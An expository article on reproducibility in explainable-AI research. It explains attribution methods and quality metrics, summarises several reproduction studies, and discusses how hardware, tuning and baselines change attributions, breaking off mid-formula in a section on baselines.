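# Reproducibility in explainable AI research and the role of standard software for attribution and dataset-wide analysis

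## What feature attribution is and what it means to reproduce an explanation study

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that develops ways to show how a trained model arrives at its outputs. Much of it deals with feature attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributed to one prediction. A feature can be a pixel, a word or a column in a table. The scores for one input form an attribution map, and for images researchers usually draw it as a heatmap over the picture. They publish these maps, compare the methods that produce them and draw conclusions about what models have learned. Reproducibility concerns whether someone else can obtain the same maps and scores, and whether the conclusions still hold when they do.

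An image classifier might be a network that receives a photograph and returns a score for each of a thousand labels. If its highest score for one photograph is "fireboat", an attribution method might return a heatmap that is bright over the jets of water and dim over the hull. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) formally defines attribution. The network is a function F of n input numbers. An attribution of its prediction at an input x, relative to a baseline x′, is a list (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x). The baseline is a reference input, such as a black image, that represents the absence of the features. The definition does not specify what "contribution" means, and attribution methods differ mainly in how they define it.

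A heatmap explains one prediction. If the bright region had been a photographer's watermark in the corner, that would be some evidence that the watermark mattered for this photograph, but almost none about how often the network relies on watermarks in the other fireboat photographs. To find that out, a researcher needs to compare the maps of many photographs, which is called dataset-wide analysis. In *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026) call explanations of single predictions "local" and descriptions of the whole model "global". They point out that inspecting the maps of a large dataset by hand takes a lot of work. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) automates part of it by clustering the maps.

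### The main attribution methods

The simplest method uses the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input number. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight is a fair measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the class score S with respect to the pixels. One backward pass through the network yields all of them. The resulting saliency map takes absolute values and keeps the largest one across the colour channels c:

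M(i, j) = max over c of |∂S/∂I(i, j, c)|

Simonyan and colleagues also computed ten maps per photograph, using cropped and mirrored versions, and averaged them. Anyone who reimplemented the method from the formula alone would miss this step.

Gradient × input keeps the sign of the slope and multiplies it by the feature's value. For a model f:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Both scores depend on the slope at a single point, and the slope can be zero where the feature plainly matters. Sundararajan and colleagues gave the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z for positive z and 0 otherwise. Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output rises from 0 to 1. But the function is flat from x = 1 onwards, so at x = 2 the gradient is 0, and so is gradient × input. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, accumulates the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

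φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 along half of the line and 0 along the other half, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Software replaces the integral with a finite sum, which takes 20 to 300 calls to the network according to Sundararajan and colleagues.

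Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. From the baseline (1, 0), it gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. Both results are correct, because each measures the change from a different baseline. Researchers disagree about the right baseline even for photographs. Sundararajan and colleagues regarded the black image as the natural choice, while Sarpong and Commey call a zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average one. One reason to avoid a black baseline is that the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ in the formula is then zero for any black pixel, so that pixel gets no credit, however much the network depends on it.

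Gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in *SmoothGrad* (2017), adds random noise to the image n times, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

φ̂(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ φ(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Smilkov and colleagues set SmoothGrad's noise level, σ, to between 10 and 20 per cent of the difference between the image's largest and smallest pixel values. Some versions of SmoothGrad average the signed gradients, and others average their absolute values. Sarpong and Commey show that these versions differ mathematically as well as visually. The signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed copy of the model, while the average of absolute values is not the gradient of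 any smoothed model.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is its average effect on v when the n features arrive in random order:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over every set S that leaves out i

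Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on this idea and proved that, within a broad class of additive explanations, only one solution has three desirable properties. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists them as local accuracy (the scores sum correctly), missingness (an absent feature scores zero) and consistency (a feature's score does not fall when the model changes to depend on it more). That solution still depends on a choice by the researcher, because v(S) is undefined until the absent features are replaced with something. A researcher can draw replacements from reference data without regard to the remaining features, or use only values that fit those features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two choices agree only when the features are statistically independent, which real features seldom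 are. Exact computation takes on the order of 2ⁿ evaluations, so in practice libraries estimate the values from samples.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) treats the model as a black box. It makes perturbed copies of the input, records the model's prediction for each and weights the copies by their closeness to the original. It then fits a small, readable model to these predictions, typically a linear one, whose coefficients serve as the attribution. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) placed LIME and several other methods in one family with Shapley values. KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, is a LIME-style regression with a particular choice of weights.

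Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network. It begins with the score of the class in question and redistributes that score layer by layer until it reaches the input. The governing principle is conservation. If Rᵢ is the relevance of neuron i, then

Σᵢ Rᵢ (layer l) = Σⱼ Rⱼ (layer l + 1) = f(x)

so the total stays the same on the way down. Propagation rules determine how each neuron's relevance divides among the neurons below it, and there are many such rules.

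Gradients depend only on the function that a network computes, so two networks with equal outputs for every input receive equal gradient maps. This property is called implementation invariance, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP among the methods that have it. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that LRP does not. They considered this a defect because training can end at either of two parameter settings that compute the same function, and the LRP explanations may then differ for reasons unrelated to the predictions. Reproducing a published LRP map therefore requires knowing the particular form of the network as well as its input-output behaviour.

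### The stages of an explanation study

A heatmap in a published paper and a claim that one method explains better than another both result from a series of decisions. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist of what an attribution study should report. The checklist is not an agreed standard, but most of its items match the stages below.

| Stage | What the researcher does | What somebody else needs in order to repeat it |
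|---|---|---|
| Train a model | Fits a network to data, or downloads one | Architecture, training data, preprocessing and the trained weights; without the weights, the training settings and random seed |
| Choose a method and its settings | Decides what to explain and how | The output under explanation, the unit that counts as a feature, the baseline, the number of steps or samples, the noise level |
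| Run a library | Computes the attribution maps | The library and its version, every default left in place, the seed, the hardware |
| Score the explanations | Applies one or more quality metrics | The metric, its settings, and any normalisation of the maps beforehand |
| Summarise over samples | Averages scores and picks maps to show | Which inputs, how many, whether misclassified ones count, and the form of the average |
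| Draw a conclusion | States what the results mean | The range of models, data and settings that the claim covers |

Several of these entries matter more than they appear to, including the choice of which output to explain. A classifier produces a raw score for each class, and a softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of "fireboat" can therefore rise because the evidence for fireboats grew or because the evidence for every other label shrank. Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores for this reason when they generated images that maximise a class score. If a paper refers only to "the gradient of the prediction", readers can't tell whether it means the gradient of the raw score or of the probability.

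Researchers may also change how an attribution map is displayed by taking absolute values, clipping extremes, smoothing, rescaling or recolouring it, so two identical sets of scores can look quite different on the page.

Scoring explanations adds more settings. *Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2022) presents a toolkit for this and illustrates it with pixel flipping, a metric that removes pixels in order of attributed importance and records how the output falls. Even its short code example involves three choices: it replaces removed pixels with black, removes 28 features at each step, and leaves the attributions unnormalised.

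A report of a few lines can give a reader enough to rebuild most of an attribution computation. Sarpong and Commey's sample entry for Integrated Gradients lists a ResNet-50 image classifier, the raw score of the predicted class, single pixels as features, a baseline made by blurring the image with a width of 30 pixels, and a straight path of 200 steps. It also gives the error from using 200 steps, which is below 1 per cent relative to a run with 2,000. Even this entry omits the library and its version.

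### Three senses of reproducing a study

Suppose a study concludes that Integrated Gradients explains a certain classifier more faithfully than gradient × input does. One way to check this is to rerun the study's code with the same data and settings. A more demanding check is to reimplement the method and the metric, perhaps retrain the network too, and see whether the scores are statistically similar. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, follows earlier work in calling this results reproducibility and in using inferential reproducibility to mean that the conclusion still holds when the experimental setup changes. In the example, inferential reproducibility would mean that Integrated Gradients is still more faithful with a blurred baseline instead of a black one, or on a different architecture.

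A study can be reproducible in one sense but not in another. Rerunning the original code repeats any programming errors, so matching the published numbers exactly is not evidence that the code is correct. An independent implementation has a fair chance of exposing such errors. Even if every laboratory can obtain the same scores, the conclusion they support may hold for only one baseline.

Even rerunning a study's original code may not give the same results. SmoothGrad, LIME and sampled Shapley values all use random numbers, so their attributions vary with the seed even when the network is fixed. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, note that floating-point arithmetic can also give different results on different hardware. They cite several studies in which supposedly equivalent implementations of one algorithm, or the same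 implementation on different platforms, differed significantly in accuracy. Software versions also change, so a script that ran at publication may not run five years later.

Authors use all these terms differently. Raff and colleagues reviewed 101 papers published since 2017 that described themselves as being about repeatability, reproducibility or replicability, and found that the terms were used more or less interchangeably. Fewer than half of the papers were mainly about one of those three topics in the strict sense; the most common subject was how to choose between competing models. In the scheme that Raff and colleagues adapt from the Association for Computing Machinery, "reproducibility" means that a different team obtains the results by rerunning the original code on the original data. Nguyen's "results reproducibility" is close to their "replicability", where a different team uses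 different code, different data or both. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that an explanation paper "reproduces" unless its author specifies what stayed fixed.

### The missing correct answer

Researchers can check a classifier's label against the labels people gave the test photographs, but they have no such labels for the pixels that the network used. Hedström and colleagues trace the difficulty of evaluating explanations to this gap. The field has no accepted definition of a correct explanation, and so no ground truth to compare against.

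If the fireboat heatmap is brightest over an empty patch of sky, there are several possible causes. The network may depend on the sky because of a chance pattern in its training photographs. The method may have assigned credit to the wrong pixels, as the gradient does where the function is flat. Or the code may contain a mistake, such as swapped colour channels or the wrong class index. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical test they could think of would distinguish between a faulty model, a faulty attribution method and the side effects of altering the image.

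People cannot reliably judge whether a heatmap is correct by looking at it. The context around an object can contribute to a prediction, even though people expect the bright pixels to lie on the object itself. For a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, Integrated Gradients also highlighted pixels on the leaf, and Sundararajan and colleagues thought this could well be right. A heatmap may look sensible only because the method tends to highlight the shapes the viewer expects to matter.

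One partial check for Integrated Gradients is to add up the scores and compare the sum with f(x) − f(x′). A large gap points to a bug or too few steps, but code that followed the wrong path from the baseline to the input would still pass, because every path gives the same total. Sarpong and Commey describe another check, a protocol by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers. The experimenters insert a known shortcut word into the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and then see whether an attribution method ranks that word near the top. This provides a ground truth, but only for models with a planted cue.

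Sundararajan and colleagues instead asked which methods satisfy axioms, or properties that any attribution should have. Axioms rule out some methods but leave more than one to choose from, because reasonable people can start from different lists. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value gives ½ to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves called a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective".

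When two laboratories obtain different heatmaps for the same photograph, they have no correct answer to check against, so they can only trace the choices that led to each. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both maps explain the same output at the same feature size, then comparing baselines and the treatment of absent features, and finally measuring each method's approximation error against a run that uses more computation. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a real disagreement between methods.

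### What quality metrics measure

Without a correct answer to compare against, researchers score explanations on properties that a good explanation ought to have. The 2022 version of Quantus sorted its 27 metrics into six categories:

- Faithfulness metrics estimate how well the attribution reflects what the model computes, usually by changing features and watching the output; pixel flipping is one, and infidelity, which compares predicted with actual output changes, is another.
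- Robustness metrics measure how much the attribution moves when the input changes slightly.
- Localisation metrics measure how much of the attribution falls inside a region that people have marked as relevant, such as a box around the object.
- Complexity metrics measure whether a few features carry most of the attribution or many features share it.
- Randomisation metrics measure whether the attribution changes, as it should, when random values replace the model's trained weights or when the explained class changes.
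- Axiomatic metrics test whether the computed scores satisfy a stated mathematical property, such as completeness.

A map can have one of these properties without the others. If a network relies on a watermark outside the box, a faithful map will score badly on localisation, while an unfaithful map that traces the boat will score well. Faithfulness metrics also have a weakness, which Sundararajan and colleagues raised in 2017. An image with its highest-ranked pixels removed looks like nothing in the training data, and the network's output may fall for that reason alone.

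Sarpong and Commey report a randomisation test in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of standard image classifiers with random ones. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, still produced visually similar maps, so its maps cannot support strong claims about what a particular network has learned. Passing the test does not show that a method is useful, because its attributions can change with the weights without helping anyone understand the model.

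## What happened when others repeated explanation papers

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) studied the reproducibility of AI research in general, using the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. Eight of the 30 papers needed data or hardware that they could not obtain. They spent at most 40 working hours on each of the other 22 and did not contact the original authors. They counted an experiment as reproduced if it gave identical output, or if different output led to the same conclusion. By this standard, they reproduced six papers fully and five partly, while six failed and five gave no result.

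Gundersen and colleagues reproduced six of the seven papers that shared both code and data (86 per cent), but only five of the 15 that shared only data (33 per cent). The count of 15 comes from their summary table and fits the 33 per cent; the "five out of ten" in one sentence of their article is a slip.

With seven papers in a group, a single verdict changes the rate by 14 percentage points, and one verdict is in doubt. The table of individual papers lists a 2014 study of hyperspectral images as a failure but shows no failed experiment for it. If that verdict is right, the rate for shared code and data is five of seven, or 71 per cent. "Fully reproduced" is also a weaker description than it seems. Gundersen and colleagues completed every experiment in only three of the 22 papers, and their totals add up only if "fully reproduced" means that none of a paper's completed experiments failed.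 For one of the six, they completed one experiment out of ten.

They also recorded which problems accompanied failed reproductions. Five papers used a dataset that differed from the version online, and four did not describe how they split the data into training, validation and test sets. They could not reproduce any of these papers. Four papers had missing random seeds, and they reproduced all four. This is only weak evidence that seeds don't matter, because a reader can notice a missing seed only in shared code, and most papers with shared code were reproducible anyway.

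The reproduction rate depends heavily on what counts as success. Gundersen and colleagues cite three studies in which researchers simply ran the released code and could repeat only 25, 26 and 32 per cent of the work they selected. They also cite a 2019 study in which Edward Raff reimplemented 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code. He succeeded with 63.5 per cent of them, and with 84 per cent of those where he had contact with the authors.

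These figures are weak evidence about explanation papers. The 2012–2016 sample predates Integrated Gradients and SHAP but includes one early explanation paper, Zeiler and Fergus's 2014 work on visualising convolutional networks. Gundersen and colleagues completed none of that paper's 20 experiments in the time allowed. Explanation researchers seldom raised reproducibility as an issue in those years. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, collected the open challenges named in 58 papers, most of them surveys of the field, and only one named reproducibility.

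### Faithful Vision Transformers

Teams that each repeated a single explanation paper provide more specific evidence. Two of them chose Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, a spotlight paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. A vision transformer is an image classifier that uses attention weights to combine information from different parts of a picture, and researchers often derive heatmaps from those weights. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels can alter both the heatmap and the prediction. Hu and colleagues proposed a defence, denoised diffusion smoothing, which adds random noise to the image, removes it with a diffusion model (a network trained to clean up noisy images) and passes the result to the transformer.

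Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, repeated two of the experiments. In one, they attacked images from a set of 4,276, computed heatmaps and measured how well the bright areas matched the marked outline of the object. In the other, they applied a form of pixel flipping and recorded the classifier's accuracy.

The table gives mean intersection over union, one of their scores for the outline experiment, where higher is better. This is the area that the heatmap and the marked region share, divided by the area that either covers, averaged over object and background.

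| Heatmap method, under attack | Hu and colleagues | Kurek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Attention rollout | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| LRP | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Transformer Attribution with smoothing | 0.65 | 0.58 |

The main claim, that smoothing improves Transformer Attribution, held in the repetition, where the improvement was larger (0.06 against 0.03 in the original). But every score was lower than the published one, and the order of the methods changed. LRP went from second best of the five unsmoothed methods to worst. It did better than attention rollout in the original study but much worse in the repetition.

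Hu and colleagues had also presented smoothing as an add-on for any vision transformer. Kurek and colleagues tried it with six heatmap methods on two networks. On the second network, DeiT, smoothing raised the overlap score for Transformer Attribution from 0.46 to 0.60 but lowered the score for raw attention from 0.44 to 0.38, and it did not help rollout or LRP. They rejected the claim that smoothing is efficient because it sometimes increased the running time more than tenfold.

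Kurek and colleagues also found a counterexample to one theorem as stated, judged the proof of another insufficient, and supplied revised versions of both. The formal definition of a "faithful" transformer requires its predictions and its most important features to stay nearly the same when the input changes slightly. They thought "robust" would be a better word, and this property does count as robustness in the usual classification of quality metrics.

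The only public repository that Kurek and colleagues found held a demonstration notebook. It produced heatmaps very similar or nearly identical to the published ones, but most of the scripts behind the published scores were missing. The notebook varied the amount of noise where the article gave a single value. The article did not say how many noisy copies of each image to combine, so the team used two, as in the notebook. The original authors told the team by email that the notebook was out of date but never supplied the newer code. Kurek and colleagues suspect that the newer code accounts for the higher published scores. They could not explain the gap for Grad-CAM, where the implementations they compared were identical.

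They also left out two datasets, COCO and Cityscapes, because they lacked the scripts, trained weights and computing power, and they used 4,000 of the 50,000 available images in the pixel-flipping experiment. A separate team, Changlani and colleagues (2025), also had difficulties and likewise concluded, in *Reproducibility Study of "Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers"*, that the main claims hold.

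### LICO

A repetition of LICO (language-image consistency) went much worse. Lei and colleagues introduced LICO in 2023 to make image classifiers' heatmaps more informative. It adds two terms to the training loss, both using a text encoder, a network that turns class names and prompts into numerical features. A manifold-matching term makes the similarities between images in a batch resemble the similarities between their text features. An optimal-transport term ties the classifier's individual feature maps to individual words of the prompt. Lei and colleagues reported better heatmaps and higher accuracy, with larger benefits for tasks with more classes.

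Fletcher, van der Klis and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility study of "LICO"*, found none of these benefits consistently. They trained classifiers with and without LICO on four image datasets and scored the heatmaps by insertion and deletion. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores pixels in order of importance; if the order is good, the class probability rises quickly. Deletion is a form of pixel flipping, and a low score is good. The combined score, insertion minus deletion, where higher is better, was lower with LICO in nine of the 11 combinations of dataset and heatmap method they tested.

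Accuracy also fell slightly, from 93.9 to 93.6 per cent on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10 and from 78.1 to 77.3 per cent on the hundred-class CIFAR-100. These drops are about as large as the variation between training runs, so they are stronger evidence that accuracy did not improve than that it got worse. When the team trained on only 2,500 CIFAR-100 images, accuracy fell much further, from 28.5 to 18.6 per cent. But their results in that setting were generally far below the published ones, and they suspected that the original experiment included a step the article does not mention.

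Fletcher and colleagues did reproduce one part of the original study. When they used each loss term alone, the manifold-matching term gave better accuracy than the optimal-transport term, as Lei and colleagues had reported. This led them to suspect the optimal-transport term. Its released code reduced the text features to a single vector per class, whereas the article describes matching individual words, and they believed that this made the term meaningless. They rewrote the term from the article's description but still could not reproduce the published results.

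The released code also lacked the training loop and the manifold-matching loss, and the article did not state the size of the network used for the CIFAR experiments. The team wrote to the original authors for more than four weeks. Code appeared after the team pointed out that the repository had none, but nobody answered their questions.

Fletcher and colleagues concluded only that the results can't be reproduced from the article and the public code. This doesn't prove that LICO doesn't work, since their version may differ from the original in a way that matters, and they trained on only a fifth of ImageNet, the largest dataset, in a single run.

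### Who repeats papers, and which ones they choose

Both reports described in detail above came from the University of Amsterdam, where repeating a paper has been a student exercise. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes 30 reports that students there submitted to the 2020–2021 round of the ML Reproducibility Challenge, which invites people to repeat published machine-learning papers. The challenge accepted 23 reports in total, including nine of these 30. The main criticisms of the rejected reports were that they covered only a fraction of the original work or offered no new insight.

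Graduate courses have shaped this literature from the start. According to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), the organisers of a 2018 forerunner chose a conference whose dates suited graduate courses, and most participants took part for their final course project.

This affects which papers get repeated and which reports get published. Students need experiments that fit into a term and require little computing power; Kurek and colleagues had half of one graphics processor. A preference for new insight probably makes reports that simply confirm a result less likely to be published. It also encourages teams to add something of their own. For example, *Reproducibility Study of "SLICE"* (Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) repeated a paper on a stabilised form of LIME, proposed a further variant that works on a regular grid, and called for fairer tests of how well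 such explanations match the model.

Several teams may also pick the same paper, so counting reports would count some papers twice. Besides the two reports on vision transformers, there are two on *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, a paper about explaining networks trained without labels. One is by Papp, Wagenbach and colleagues (2023), and the other, *[Re] Reproducibility Study of "Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models"* (2023), is from Amsterdam.

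A collection like this cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for explanation research, and it is hard to tell whether such an estimate would be too high or too low. A student team may make a mistake and record a failure that an experienced group would have avoided, while teams may not even try to repeat papers that have no usable code. Gundersen and colleagues had a more systematic sample, but they chose highly cited papers, which they expected to be more reproducible than average.

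### Studies with human participants

An explanation may also be meant to help people, and testing whether it does requires human participants. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large bibliographic database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128 (0.7 per cent) reported a human evaluation.

The true share is almost certainly higher. Suh and colleagues checked only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Their list did not include "user study", a common name for this kind of work. They cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five had evaluated explanations with users. They argue that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7 per cent, which is fair, but the gap between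 0.7 and 20 per cent shows how much the estimate depends on the search. Their count also does not show how many of the human evaluations would hold up if repeated. Some would be hard to repeat at all, since 13 of the 128 papers did not report the number of participants.

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, made unusual efforts to let others repeat their work. They trained a classifier on pictures they had generated of two kinds of abstract animal, then asked people which attributes, such as colour or leg position, affected its predictions. Because they controlled the pictures, they could measure which attributes did. They registered their hypotheses in advance and set out to release the dataset, model, code and tutorial videos, since all of these can influence the result.

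In the main study, people who saw a plain grid of images sorted by the classifier's output answered 80.8 per cent of the questions correctly. Those who saw counterfactuals, images altered to change the classifier's output, scored 84.5 per cent, which was not significantly different. Those who saw automatically discovered visual concepts scored 32.2 per cent, worse than guessing.

Sixt and colleagues estimated that repeating both of their studies, with 50 and 240 participants, would cost around £2,500 without software licences. Comparing a single explanation method with the plain grid would cost about £1,400. They spent around £5,000 themselves, including pilot studies and licences.

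Their two studies both included the plain grid, so they also give an idea of how much results can vary between groups of participants. After exclusions, the 43 people in the smaller study answered 73.4 per cent of the questions correctly, against 80.8 per cent for the 71 who saw the grid in the main study. For the question about the shape of the animals' blocks, the figures were 74.4 and 93.0 per cent. An outside team that got the lower figure might well have reported that it could not reproduce the higher one.

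## How retraining and method settings change an attribution

Missing code and unstated settings caused much of the trouble in those repetitions. But even with the complete code and the same library, a second team may train a slightly different network. The team also inherits settings, such as the baseline, that have no agreed value in the field.

### The same code on a different machine

Computers round floating-point numbers after every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. As a result, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many threads and may combine the partial sums in a different order on each run. Each resulting difference is usually tiny, but training carries it through thousands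 of weight updates.

Leventi-Peetz and Östreich (2022), in *Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)*, tried to remove all randomness from training a small TensorFlow network to distinguish cats from dogs using 2,000 photographs. They fixed the seeds of Python, NumPy and TensorFlow, gave separate seeds to the random image changes and to dropout (which switches off random neurons during training), and set three environment variables. Repeated training then gave the same weights and accuracy on any one machine, but the results differed between machines. After 90 passes through the data, accuracy was 0.849 on a GPU and 0.836 on a CPU.

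In the first layer, the nine weights that Leventi-Peetz and Östreich print have the same signs on the GPU and the CPU, and three of them agree to within 0.006. Their description of the two sets of weights as "completely different" is therefore too strong for that layer. Near the output the weights have little in common; the first one printed is 0.020 on the GPU and −0.137 on the CPU.

They explained both networks with Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal feature maps by the gradient of the class score and adds them into a coarse heatmap. The network trained on the GPU classified a photograph of a chow-chow as a dog with 88 per cent probability, and the one trained on the CPU classified it as a cat with 76 per cent. The heatmaps also differed, but because they explain different answers, the comparison does not show whether the image regions supporting "dog" changed. They also compared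 the maps only by eye, on this one photograph. The experiment shows that a change of hardware can alter a network and its explanation, but not how often this happens or how large the effect usually is.

A second, more complicated network was harder to control. Its training became deterministic on a GPU only after one type of layer was replaced and the shortcut connections were removed, which left little in common with the original design. The original design trained deterministically on a CPU, but each pass took about 52 seconds, compared with 18 for ordinary training on the GPU. Networks trained on two different CPUs still gave different results for the chow-chow.

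Pretrained networks gave much more consistent results. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich ran two downloaded image classifiers, Inception V3 and Xception, on all five of their machines. The class probabilities differed only after the fourth decimal place, and each network's explanations stayed the same. Researchers who want others to obtain the same heatmaps should therefore publish the trained weights, because a training script with fixed seeds is not enough. With the weights alone, however, a reader can repeat one network's explanation but cannot learn whether a second training run would support the same conclusion.

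Software updates cause the same problem more slowly. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich report a warning in TensorFlow's documentation that computed values may change at any time and that users should rely only on approximate accuracy, but they found no account of how such changes affect a network's classifications or explanations.

### Models with nearly equal accuracy

Researchers also retrain models on purpose, to tune them. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, studied what tuning does to attributions, using a model simple enough to rule out most other causes. The task was to tell tumour samples from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes, in public data from The Cancer Genome Atlas. The model was logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, whose weight vector w minimises

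½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ loss(w; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where xᵢ holds the gene measurements of patient i and yᵢ the correct label. A small C makes the penalty dominate and keeps all the weights small. For given data and a given C, this problem has exactly one solution, so seeds play no part in the result.

Bensmail divided the patients into training and test sets in 100 different ways and fitted 100 models to each training set, with C ranging from 0.001 to 1,000. For each split, Bensmail used SHAP and LIME to explain all 100 models on the same 200 test patients, who were hard for a separate reference model to classify. A model's explanation was its average attribution for each gene over these patients, and the 50 genes with the largest averages formed its gene panel.

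Average accuracy over the 10,000 models was 98.4 per cent. Models with small and large C differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different genes highest. Under LIME, the gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 of the small-C models in 73 splits and of the large-C models in none. CCK was in the top 50 of the small-C models in 2 splits and of the large-C models in 87. These examples are among the most extreme. The panels from the two ends of the range of C had a Jaccard index (shared genes divided by all the genes in either panel) of 0.505, or about 34 shared genes out of 50.

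The models were only approximately equal in accuracy. The small-C models were more accurate in 96 of the 100 splits, so a researcher who cared about even tiny differences would have a reason to prefer them. Bensmail treats models within one percentage point of each other in accuracy as interchangeable, a tolerance taken from earlier work.

Software defaults can determine which genes look important without anyone noticing. The machine-learning library scikit-learn uses C = 1 by default, and in every split this value fell among the large-C models. The library's automatic search tries ten values between 0.0001 and 10,000, which cover both groups, so the genes that look important depend on the value it selects.

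Researchers often average attributions over many models to make them more stable. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who each averaged attributions over ten splits and ten values of C. With C between 0.01 and 10, a plausible search range, HMGCS2 appeared in none of the 50 averaged panels. Only one of the ten values lay at the end of the range where that gene's group was strongest, and the other nine outweighed it in the average.

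In another simulation, each researcher used two tuning ranges, one centred on C = 0.01 and one on C = 10, and from each drew up a shortlist of ten genes for laboratory follow-up. After 25 genes that both kinds of model rank highly were removed, the two shortlists shared 2.4 genes on average. The average accuracies of the models behind them differed by 0.06 percentage points. Averaging had therefore made the shortlist depend on the tuning range, which papers tend to mention only as a technical detail, if at all.

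The effect of retraining on an attribution depends strongly on the model and on what changes between runs. Bensmail measured this effect with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two attributions point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

| Models | What changed between fits | Mean cosine similarity of SHAP attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees, 100 per split | Random seed | 0.984 |
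| Neural network, 100 per split | Random seed | 0.857 |
| Reconstructed radiation-resistance workflow, 20 fits | Training patients | 0.018 |

The last row comes from a reconstruction of Lewis and Kemp's 2021 workflow, which predicts from 22,835 gene measurements whether a tumour resists radiation. Two refits typically shared about nine of their top 50 genes. Each refit had its own test patients, which might have explained the difference, so Bensmail compared pairs of refits on the same 40 patients. The Jaccard index was 0.108, almost the same as before. It was 0.887 when the model stayed fixed and only the patients changed, so the disagreement came from the models. But the models varied in quality. Their area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, ranged from 0.745 to 0.883.

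Correlation between genes is a likely reason for such results. If two genes carry nearly the same information, a model can use either one, or some of both, with little effect on its predictions. In Bensmail's tumour data, compressing the genes into uncorrelated components removed the split between small-C and large-C explanations. But compression also discards much of the data, so this test does not prove that correlation was the cause.

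If two models use different genes, faithful explanations of them should differ too, so none of this counts against SHAP or LIME. The mistake is to treat one model's attribution as a finding about tumours. A more cautious approach, which Bensmail attributes to Laberge and colleagues (2023), is to report only statements about importance that hold for every sufficiently accurate model. This leaves many pairs of features unranked.

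### Baselines and background data

Even with a fixed model, an attribution depends on the reference input, or baseline. In the earlier example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5) from the baseline (0, 0). From the baseline (0, 1), it gives (1, 0), because only x₁ changes between the baseline and the input.

Both pairs add up to 1, as completeness requires, because the function rises from 0 to 1 in both cases. The sum therefore can't show which baseline is better. For a general baseline (a, b), the scores are

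φ₁ = (1 − a)(1 + b)/2 and φ₂ = (1 − b)(1 + a)/2

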